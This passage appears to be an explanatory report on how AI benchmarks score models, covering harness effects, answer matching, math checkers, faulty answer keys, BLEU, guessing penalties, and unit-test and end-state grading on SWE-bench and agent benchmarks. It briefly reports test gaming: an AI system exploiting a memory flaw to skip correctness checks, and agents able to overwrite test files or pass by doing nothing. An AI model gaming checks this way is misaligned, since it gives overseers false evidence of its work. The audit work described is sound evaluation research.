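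OpenAI had demonstrated the effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest messages when the history grew too long. Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games with that harness and 38.3% when OpenAI fixed both problems. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues got 95.35% from Sol on the same games by having it write each game's rules as a program and use the program to plan. They also took the games that scored below 80, reran them at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which raises the figure.

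These scores measure a model and its harness together. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended its standard setup as the fair way to compare companies. ARC Prize had reason to distrust custom harnesses. With one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another, which suggests that people had built the solution into the harness. This concern hardly applies to GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%, because preserving reasoning and condensing histories are general features that contain nothing about the games. People also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The 100% is therefore good evidence that the model can learn these games efficiently, though the 70.3% is the score to compare with other models' standard scores.

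The choice of setup can reverse a ranking. On the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 led with about 80%, but in its overall results ARC Prize lists it at 97.72%, behind GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%. Comparing scores from different setups is worse. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the first score came from the adapted harness and the second from the standard one. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

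### Running time as a score

Outside games, the score often comes from a measurement. Google DeepMind used the program-search system AlphaEvolve to speed up a matrix-multiplication routine used in training its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve searched for better rules for dividing large matrices into tiles, and each rule was scored by the routine's measured running time. These rules affect the routine's speed but not its result.

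Novikov and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the routine became 23% faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training by only 1% because the routine accounts for only part of the training time. A timing also applies only to the inputs and hardware measured. The researchers partly addressed this by searching with half of the matrix sizes they had collected and testing the result on the other half. Running time also doesn't measure whether engineers can read and maintain the code.

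For most programs, running time doesn't measure correctness. A program that returns immediately without doing the work would get the best time, so the grader also needs to test the output, and that test can be flawed. In 2025 the company Sakana AI announced large speed-ups for programs that its AI system had written for graphics chips. It then acknowledged that the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check.

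## Comparing an answer with a reference answer

Most benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics compare a model's answer with a stored reference answer. The comparison can be as strict as looking for one letter or as loose as asking a language model whether two answers mean the same thing.

### Reading off a letter

The reference answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, but models often reply in sentences, so the grader needs a rule for finding the letter. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), models are prompted to reply with only a letter, and the grader takes the last letter that fits an "answer" pattern or stands alone on a line. A reply with no such letter counts as wrong.

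How a grader treats replies it can't read can change a score considerably. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a language model serves as a fallback, reading the replies that the rule can't. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, the rule alone read 97 replies, of which 52 were right (53.6%). With the fallback, the grader read 137 replies, of which 67 were right (48.9%). Counting the other 40 replies as wrong would have given 38%. This is mostly a problem with weak models, and about 90% of the models tested never needed the fallback.

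A more serious objection is that the options give hints. For *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 83% on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam benchmark, it reached 41%, where random guessing would give 10%. A language model wrote many of MMLU-Pro's wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that this makes them easier to recognise. A model that also sees the question may not use such hints, but we can't tell from its score.

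### Matching words

Without options, the strictest method is exact match, which gives 1 if the two strings are identical (usually after removing punctuation and capitals) and 0 otherwise. Token F1 is more lenient and gives credit for shared words. Precision here is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and

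F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the train journey with the reference answer "3 hours", the two methods give these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| It takes 3 hours | Yes | 0 | 0.67 |
| 180 minutes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 4 hours | No | 0 | 0.5 |

F1 gives credit to the full-sentence answer, but it also scores a wrong answer above a correct one. *SanSi* (2026) points out that both methods partly measure an answer's form.

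### Allowing for rounding

For numbers, a grader can accept any answer close enough to the reference. With a relative tolerance t, it accepts an answer a for a reference b if |a − b| ≤ t × |b|. The verifier that Xin found accepting off-by-one answers uses t = 1/10,000, but that tolerance is too tight to accept 0.333 when the reference is 1/3, because 0.333 is off by one part in 1,000.

No single value of t suits every question, because a count has to be exact and a laboratory measurement doesn't. One solution is to store a tolerance rule with the reference answer, as *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) does for questions about solar cells.

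### "0.5" against "1/2"

Grading mathematical answers takes more than a numerical tolerance, because the same value can be written in many forms. Suppose the reference is `\frac{1}{2}`, which is one half in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics. A model's reply ends with `\boxed{0.5}`, the usual way to mark a final answer. The reply is correct, but a grader can mark it wrong at three points.

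**Extraction.** The grader has to extract 0.5 from the box around it. Xin put correct answers in boxes and gave them to two configurations of Math-Verify, Hugging Face's checker. The default, which reads LaTeX, accepted 75.1%, and one restricted to plain expressions accepted 8.0%. A separate checker that only tidies up strings accepted none. Xin doesn't count these rejections as defects, since not every checker claims to unpack boxes, but an evaluator who overlooks this will still mark correct answers wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the extraction method alone can change scores on MATH, a large set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

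**Parsing.** Next, the grader turns each string into a mathematical object, here a fraction and a decimal. Small differences in notation can make parsing fail. For example, the plain-expression configuration rejected `\dfrac{1}{2}` as a match for `\frac{1}{2}`, although `\dfrac` only prints the same fraction in a larger size.

If the reference answer is 1/2, a checker that compares strings rejects 0.5 because the characters differ, while one that evaluates both answers as numbers accepts it. A symbolic checker subtracts one expression from the other, simplifies the difference, and accepts the answer if it gets 0. This also works for answers with variables, such as (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1, though some expressions take too long to simplify or crash the program.

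In Xin's audit, the string-based checker rejected 25.4% of correct rewrites involving fractions and decimals, and the plain-expression configuration rejected 19.1%.

A symbolic equivalence check can also accept answers that should fail. If the task is to simplify 12/36, a model can return 12/36 and pass, since it equals 1/3. Math-Verify's default configuration accepted nearly all of the unreduced fractions in the audit. Unreduced fractions are acceptable answers to a probability question but not to an exercise on simplifying, and the checker can't distinguish between the two.

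### How often mathematical checkers are wrong

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured these errors on real model outputs in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematical training sets and collected 8,000 responses from models of different strengths. GPT-4o labelled whether each response matched the reference, and its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 1,000.

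They then tested three widely used rule-based checkers on responses from the strongest of the models, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Precision was above 99%, but average recall was 86%, so the checkers rejected about one in seven correct answers. Recall fell to 78% on the hardest of the four sets and was below 60% on a separate set of general science questions.

Recall was also lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models solve the complex questions, whose answers are hard for rules to match. Grading a leaderboard this way lowers the best models' scores more than the others', so the gap between them looks smaller than it is.

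Gupta and Joshi cite a figure that sounds much worse. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. This is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not the share of correct answers that were rejected, and it rises with the model's accuracy. If a checker rejects every wrong answer and a seventh of the correct ones, 12.5% of its rejections are mistaken when the model gets half its answers right, and 36% when the model gets 80% right.

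Xin's September 2026 audit shows how much Math-Verify's results depend on its settings. The two configurations disagreed on 49.9% of 31,266 pairs. The answers in every pair were equivalent by construction, so one configuration was wrong each time they disagreed. About a quarter of the pairs were in forms that the plain-expression configuration doesn't claim to handle, so the comparison is partly unfair to it. But if a benchmark report names only the library, readers can't tell which configuration produced the score. Xin recommends also reporting the version and the extraction settings.

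Adding rules helps, but they can't cover every notation. Huang and colleagues used a small language model to recheck the answers that the rules rejected. This raised recall by about 3 points and kept precision above 98%. However, some models trained for this job were easy to fool when they were used to supply rewards.

### Asking a model whether two answers match

A language model can also do the whole comparison, which Chandak and colleagues call answer matching. The model under test answers freely, and a second model, given the question and the reference answer, decides whether the two answers are equivalent. The second model doesn't have to determine whether the answer is true. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* uses a text pattern to find answer letters and an "equality checker" model to grade free answers.

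Chandak and colleagues compared the methods on the hardest MATH problems, where a rule-based checker supplied the correct verdicts. They used Scott's π to measure how well each method agreed with those verdicts. Scott's π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
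| DeepSeek-V3 judging without a reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

A tiny model given the reference answer graded better than a model about 400 times its size without it. In ordinary multiple choice, 85% of the grading errors were false positives, where the model being tested picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer without seeing the options.

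In the fourth row, judging each option separately put the tested model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the roughly 52% from answer matching. However, the first method often gave credit on the wrong questions. Those errors may not matter for a published average, but they do if the verdicts serve as rewards.

For answers in ordinary language, people graded 800 model responses on each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When recent models graded by answer matching, which means checking a response against the reference answer, they agreed with the human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Multiple-choice grading agreed with the humans much less. The comparison somewhat favours answer matching, because the humans also graded by comparing responses with the reference. It shows that models can match answers as people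 do, but it doesn't test whether the references are right.

Other checks point the same way:

- In *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark in Korean, a model's verdicts on 600 answers agreed with human ones at rates between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on which model had written the answers. Agreement was lowest where the human graders also disagreed with each other.
- In *SanSi*, the grading model accepted all 9,144 answers that were identical to a reference. When it regraded 500 answers under a reworded prompt, 98.0% got the same decision.
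- In the solar-cell study, regrading gave the same verdict 99.7% of the time with the reference and 97.3% without it.

The choice of method can change how models rank. Chandak and colleagues found several significant changes of rank among 17 models. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found none among six, although accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to about 70% or 71% without them. These results don't conflict, because six models have fewer chances to change places and the two studies covered different subjects. Evaluators have more reason to worry about rank changes when they compare many similar models.

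Answer matching requires questions with one correct answer, and many multiple-choice questions don't have one once the options are removed ("Which of these is a mammal?"). Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of their questions for reasons like this. They also didn't test models that try to fool the matcher, for instance by giving several answers at once. *SanSi* labels replies that list several candidates, one of them right, as "hedged" and doesn't count them as correct.

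### When the stored answer is wrong

All these methods assume that the reference answer is correct. MMLU, the benchmark on which MMLU-Pro builds, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Gema, Leang and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that 6.49% of these questions contain some kind of error. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed.

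A preprint of 1 December 2026 by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used agreement among models to find errors in MMLU's answer key. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, which differed from the key's. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' answer was right on 61 of the 63.

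One question asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The answer key listed both as falling. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to domestic spending as the import subtracts from net exports.

Unanimous disagreement with the key was thus excellent evidence that the key was wrong, but the 12 models unanimously opposed only 34 of the 85 wrong keys that Gema and colleagues had already corrected in these questions. Adding the 51 missed errors to the 63 found this way gives at least 114 wrong keys, or 2.1% of the questions. A model that answered every question correctly would score about 98% at most, so a gap of a point or two between models near the top may come entirely from errors in the key.

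The method also depends on having many strong models. An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same answer and that answer was wrong according to the key. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was right. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) used only three models, on questions about images. When two of them both disagreed with the key, they chose the same option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with about 27% by chance. Some of this agreement probably comes from wrong keys, but models also share misconceptions, so the study treats unanimity only as a reason for a person to check the question.

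Faulty reference answers are more common among the questions that look hardest. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined VQA v2, a benchmark where ten people answered each question about a photograph. At most three of the ten gave the official answer for 13% of all questions, and for 53% of the questions that every model failed. A "hard" subset built from the questions that models get wrong will therefore contain many bad questions.

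The effect on rankings can still be small. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys for 612 questions from a medical benchmark, mostly ones that leading models disagreed on or that all models got wrong. Removing the 125 questions with a confirmed flag raised the scores of all 12 models by two to three points and did not change their order, except to separate two that had tied. Scores would have risen somewhat even if the flagged keys were correct, because the audit focused on questions that models tended to miss. No clinician has reviewed the flags yet.

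### Comparing longer texts

A text can be translated or summarized well in too many ways for any list of references to cover. Traditional metrics therefore measure how much the output overlaps with one or a few human-written examples.

BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced in 2002 for machine translation, counts n-grams, or sequences of n consecutive words. Simple precision is the share of the output's n-grams that occur in the reference. Papineni and colleagues showed the flaw in this measure with the output "the the the the the the the" and the reference "The cat is on the mat". All seven words of the output occur in the reference, so this nonsensical translation has a precision of 7/7.

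BLEU therefore clips the counts. Each n-gram g earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in a single reference:

pₙ = Σ min(count of g in output, highest count of g in any one reference) / Σ count of g in output

"The" occurs twice in the reference, so the clipped precision is 2/7. No pair of words matches, so p₂ is 0. BLEU then combines the precisions for sequences of one to four words:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

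BP is a brevity penalty. It lowers the score of short outputs such as "the cat", which has perfect precision for single words and pairs. If the output length c is less than the reference length r, BP = e^(1 − r/c). Otherwise, BP is 1. For a two-word output and a six-word reference, BP is e⁻², or about 0.14.

Even with clipping, matching n-grams doesn't measure meaning. "The cat is not on the mat" shares six of its seven words and four of its six word pairs with the reference, while "A feline sits upon the rug" shares one word and no pairs. BLEU was designed for whole collections of text, where such errors partly average out, and it is much less reliable for single sentences. ROUGE, a similar family of metrics for summaries, emphasizes recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the output. Chandak and colleagues note that both correlate only weakly with human judgement when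 used to mark answers.

Newer metrics use neural networks. BERTScore converts each word or word fragment into a vector that depends on its context, pairs it with the most similar vector in the other text, and calculates precision, recall and F1 from the similarities. "Feline" can then match "cat". COMET is trained on human ratings of translations and predicts a rating from the source text, the translation and a reference.

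The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) tests such metrics against expert ratings. Its 2022 trial found that neural metrics were clearly better than BLEU, and the organisers subtitled their report *Stop Using BLEU*. In the 2025 trial, large language models did well at ranking whole translation systems, but existing metrics that use a reference did better at scoring individual segments.

### Wrong answers and blanks

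A benchmark also needs a rule for turning the grader's verdicts into points, including how much to penalize a wrong answer. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is never worse on average, even at p = 0.01.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs k points. The expected score for answering is

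p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

which is positive only if p > k / (1 + k). A penalty of 1/3 makes answering worthwhile above 25% confidence, so blind guessing among four options gains nothing. A penalty of 1 moves the threshold to 50%, and a penalty of 3 to 75%.

Take two models that each know 60 of 100 answers. One leaves the rest blank, and the other guesses and gets a quarter of them right:

| | Right | Wrong | Blank | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 |
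|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |

Without a penalty, the guesser wins by 10 points. The same scheme used as a reward would teach a policy to guess.

The AA-Omniscience benchmark uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its main index is the percentage answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so it runs from −100 to 100, and declining to answer scores zero. At launch in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

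GPT-6 Astra led with 44 after its release in September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. Claude Fable 5.1 had 43, with the highest accuracy of any model, 67%. It must therefore have answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined or partially answered only about 9%. So it gave a wrong answer to nearly three quarters of the questions it didn't get right.

Artificial Analysis calls that last figure the hallucination rate. A low rate isn't an achievement in itself. The lowest on the September list, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, and any model can reach 0% by refusing every question. (In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' index scores, so these can't be compared with earlier ones.)

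Artificial Analysis (2026) marks the same test differently in its overall Intelligence Index, giving accuracy a weight of 10% and "non-hallucination" a weight of 5%. If non-hallucination is 100% minus the hallucination rate, how confident a model must be for answering to raise its score depends on how it did on the other questions. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and 200 wrong, and declines to answer 200. It scores 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 of the 15 available points. If it then answers 100 of the declined questions and gets half of them right, accuracy rises to 65%, but the hallucination rate rises from 50% to 71%, and the total falls to 7.9. Under the plain penalty of 1, those 100 answers would not have changed the score. Under the index's scheme, the model would need to get almost 90 of them right to keep its total at 8.5.

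## Running the output: unit tests and end-state checks

Most coding benchmarks run a model's code rather than compare it with a stored solution, because two correct programs may not share a single line. They usually use unit tests, each a few lines of code that call one part of a program and fail unless the result is as expected. A test for a sorting function might give the function 3, 1, 2 and require 1, 2, 3 back. For agents that book flights or edit files, graders inspect the database or file system after the agent has finished.

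### From a bug report to a verdict

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a bug report or feature request with the code change that resolved it. One comes from Django, a framework for building websites, where a date-entry widget crashed when someone submitted an enormous year, month or day. Grading a model's fix takes five steps:

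1. The harness restores the project's code to its state just before the developers' fix. The agent gets this code and the text of the report, but no tests.
2. The agent edits the code. Its changes form a patch.
3. The harness applies the patch and adds the tests that the developers wrote for their own fix.
4. It runs two groups of tests. Those in the first group fail on the old code and should now pass. Those in the second, the regression tests, passed before and must still pass, which catches patches that break something else.
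5. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes.

A patch that passes 49 of 50 tests scores 0, the same as an empty patch. This is reasonable for software, where a fix that breaks the login page is useless, but it also means one faulty test can fail every correct patch.

Some of the original tasks had such tests. OpenAI had engineers screen 1,699 tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one, and in 2024 it published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that passed (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

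### Several attempts at one problem

Models often get more than one try, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, who introduced the HumanEval benchmark of 164 short programming problems in 2021, estimate it by generating a larger number of attempts, n, and counting the c that pass:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k failures. The fraction is therefore the chance that k randomly chosen attempts contain no success. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

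Suppose 3 of 10 attempts pass. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 30%. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible selections contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%.

A high pass@5 is useful to someone who can tell which of the five attempts works. Allowing more attempts also magnifies the effect of a lax test. If a model never solves a certain problem but the tests wrongly accept one attempt in 20, its pass@1 on that problem is 5% and its pass@20 is 64%.

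An airline that lets an agent change bookings cares more about whether the agent succeeds every time, so τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, also reports the chance that all k attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, only 3 of the 45 possible pairs of attempts are both successes, so the chance for two attempts is about 7%.

### Checking what an agent leaves behind

In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change a database. Afterwards, the grader compares the database with the state it should be in. If the customer wanted to move to a Tuesday flight, the database should contain the new booking and no longer contain the old one. Other benchmarks apply the same kind of check to files, settings or web pages.

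*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets three requirements for these checks. The grader has to accept every state that a successful agent could reach. It also has to check things that should not have changed, to catch an agent that books the right flight but also cancels someone else's. And the target state has to be complex enough that an agent can't reach it with a trivial or random change.

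τ-bench failed the last requirement. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks were deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent was supposed to look up the rules and refuse, which leaves the database as it was. An agent that did nothing also left the database as it was, so it scored 38%, which was more than an agent based on GPT-4o managed.

Zhu and colleagues audited ten popular agent benchmarks. In seven, a positive verdict didn't reliably mean that the agent had completed the task. In seven, an agent could complete tasks without the ability that the benchmark was supposed to measure, or could fail despite having it. All ten had gaps in how they reported their results. Some of the faults were large:

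| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | 38% for an agent that does nothing |
| SWE-Lancer (building software features) | Agents can overwrite the test files | 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
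| CVE-Bench (attacks on web applications) | The grader looks for a delay command in the database log without checking that it ran | 32.5 points too high |
| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | Websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

The first two rows give the score an agent could get by exploiting the fault. An agent that works honestly gains nothing from SWE-Lancer's writable test files. OSWorld's fault is harder to avoid, because a check that looks for a particular element on a live web page stops working when the site's owner redesigns the page. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the whole environment when the benchmark is released. They also corrected the faults in CVE-Bench.

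### Tests that reject correct fixes

The hidden test requires the Django date widget to return exactly the string "0-0-0" when a number is too large, but the bug report doesn't specify what to return. A fix that returned the submitted values, as the widget already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) uses this task to illustrate overspecified tests, which require details that the task description leaves open. Such tests are common because developers write them to confirm the fix they have just made and have no reason to allow for different fixes.

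In February 2026, OpenAI had at least six engineers check for these faults in each of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced a particular implementation. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description didn't mention, and the other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

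Tests can depend on arbitrary implementation details. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the goal is to make type hints appear in diagrams. The developers' fix happened to include a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. A solution that draws the diagrams correctly but calls its helper something else fails with an import error. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the developers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three fixes even though the task description mentions only one of the bugs.

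The 59.4% covers only tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. The 362 tasks outside that group probably have some faulty tests too, but at a lower rate, since o3 solved them consistently.

Strict tests can also raise the score of a model that has seen the original fix over one that works out its own. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from Django's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

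OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, after a second audit. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed that 200 of these were broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI's summary figure of about 30% lies between the two. Unlike the 59.4%, it is an estimate for the whole public set, and it may be slightly low because nobody closely reviewed the tasks the filter didn't flag.

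Models can pass broken tasks. The best model passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, but only 66% to 73% of the tasks survived the audit, so at least 8 to 14 points of that score must come from broken tasks. Some of these have tests so thin that an incomplete fix passes, which the engineers chose as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered the missing detail. OpenAI published its findings without saying which tasks were broken, as Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, so nobody outside the company can work out the score on the sound tasks alone.

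In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) measured more precisely how often tests rely on details missing from the task description. He wrote a program that lists every name, file path and fixed value that a test depends on, and checked which of them an agent could have learned or inferred from the description. In SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of larger development tasks, 25 of 98 tasks had a test that relied on an unstated name or path. The parts of a project affected by such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable parts.

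The affected parts might also be harder in other ways, so Ding tested the fault more directly by withholding a single hidden name from the reference solution, which passes by definition. In 126 of 128 cases, the tests no longer compiled. Removing the affected tests left the ranking of models largely unchanged, though scores within individual projects shifted. Across four other benchmarks, the fault affected a third or more of the tasks when the descriptions came from release notes or AI-written summaries, and almost none when people had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests.

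### Tests that accept bad fixes

The first problem researchers noticed was lax tests. HumanEval had fewer than ten tests per problem on average. In 2023, Liu and colleagues released EvalPlus, which generated about 80 times as many by using a language model and automatically mutating inputs. One HumanEval problem asks for the sorted common elements of two lists. A ChatGPT solution sorted them correctly, but its last line removed duplicates in a way that could scramble the order. The original tests never triggered this bug. EvalPlus triggered it with two copies of the list 6, 8, 1, for which the program returned 8, 1, 6. The extra tests lowered models' pass@k by up to 28.9% and showed that about a tenth of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong.

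Tests from real projects have the same weakness. Aggarwal and Hu describe SWE-ABS, a project that wrote plausible but wrong patches for SWE-bench Verified and then added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions, and all 30 changed rank. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example from Django, where the task is to stop a default sort order from affecting how database queries group results. The tests miss a patch that breaks queries with an explicit sort order.

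A project's maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into the code, may reject a patch even if it behaves correctly. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied this in March 2026. It asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches as they normally would, without telling them who or what had written each one. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

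Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches approved gets an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores on average. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

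Some of the rejected patches were clear false positives because they did not fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. These count as grading errors only if the intended standard is "the project would accept this patch" rather than "the bug is fixed". *SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) turned reviewers' additional requirements for accepting a patch into separate tests. Of 644 patches that passed the ordinary tests, 221 failed the additional ones.

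METR cautions that the gap is not evidence of a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would revise a patch after a review. Better prompting might remove many of the style problems. The maintainers reviewed old issues from a single benchmark, without the automatic checks they normally have, and may have recognised some of the human patches. METR also found that approval rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but it calls this evidence weak, and the difference is no longer significant if only the leading model of each period is counted. All of the models are now more than a year old.

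### Why estimates of wrongly rejected patches differ

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches from 27 issues. They found a patch worth merging for only one of the issues (3.7%), which seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure of 59.4%.

Most of the difference comes from what each sampled. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model repeatedly failed, while METR's patches came from models of very different strengths, and those models also fail many tasks with fair tests. Aggarwal and Hu show how much the choice of tasks matters. They had two language models read every task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both judged that a reasonable fix could fail. On a set of tasks with known labels, this method caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4%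 of the others. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified overall, but 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved and only 5% of those that at least 90% of them solved.

They also counted different things. OpenAI checked whether the tests would reject some correct solution, while METR checked whether the maintainers would merge one particular patch. METR's check therefore did not count a patch as wrongly rejected if it failed an unfair test but was also wrong, or if it fixed the bug but was badly written. The sample of 27 issues is also small, so one case in 27 gives a 95% confidence interval that runs up to about 19%.

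For current models, 3.7% is probably too low, because a model that solves nearly all the fair tasks will fail mostly unfair ones. Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests of the flagged tasks, then reran 2,186 failed patches from the top 30 submissions, and 61% passed. Some of those will be wrong patches that the looser tests accepted. When the researchers forced the same model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and most of those they inspected were incomplete fixes. If every newly passing patch on a flagged task were correct, each submission would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, so the real gain is smaller.

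### Security patches that only stop the crash

Lax tests matter most in security, where a false pass can leave people believing a vulnerable program is safe. Benchmarks for security patches often check that a proof of concept, an input known to trigger the bug, no longer crashes the program. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of 300 tasks on one such benchmark, but warns that a patch can suppress the one crash it is tested on without fixing the bug, and that models may have memorised the published fixes.

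Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 real bugs from 84 projects. Each patch first had to build, survive ten runs of the proof of concept and pass the project's existing tests. As a stricter check, they then ran the tests that the developers had written for their own fix.

| Model | Stops the crash | Passes the developers' tests |
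|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |

About a third of Opus 4.7's patches that stopped the crash failed the developers' tests. One of the bugs is in PHP's `range()` function, which produces a list of numbers or letters between two endpoints. It crashed on `range(9.9, [])`, where the second endpoint is an empty list, because the code mistook the input for text. The developers corrected the faulty condition. A more defensive patch would reject any input that reaches that point unless both endpoints are text. This would stop the crash and pass all the old tests, but it would also reject `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is meant to accept.

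The defensive patch closes the security hole but removes a feature, so a patch can fail the developers' tests without leaving a vulnerability. These tests also come from the same kind of source as SWE-bench's and may sometimes accept only one of several valid fixes, so 60.7% probably somewhat understates the share of good patches. It is still much better evidence than the 90.2%, which includes patches that treat only the symptom.

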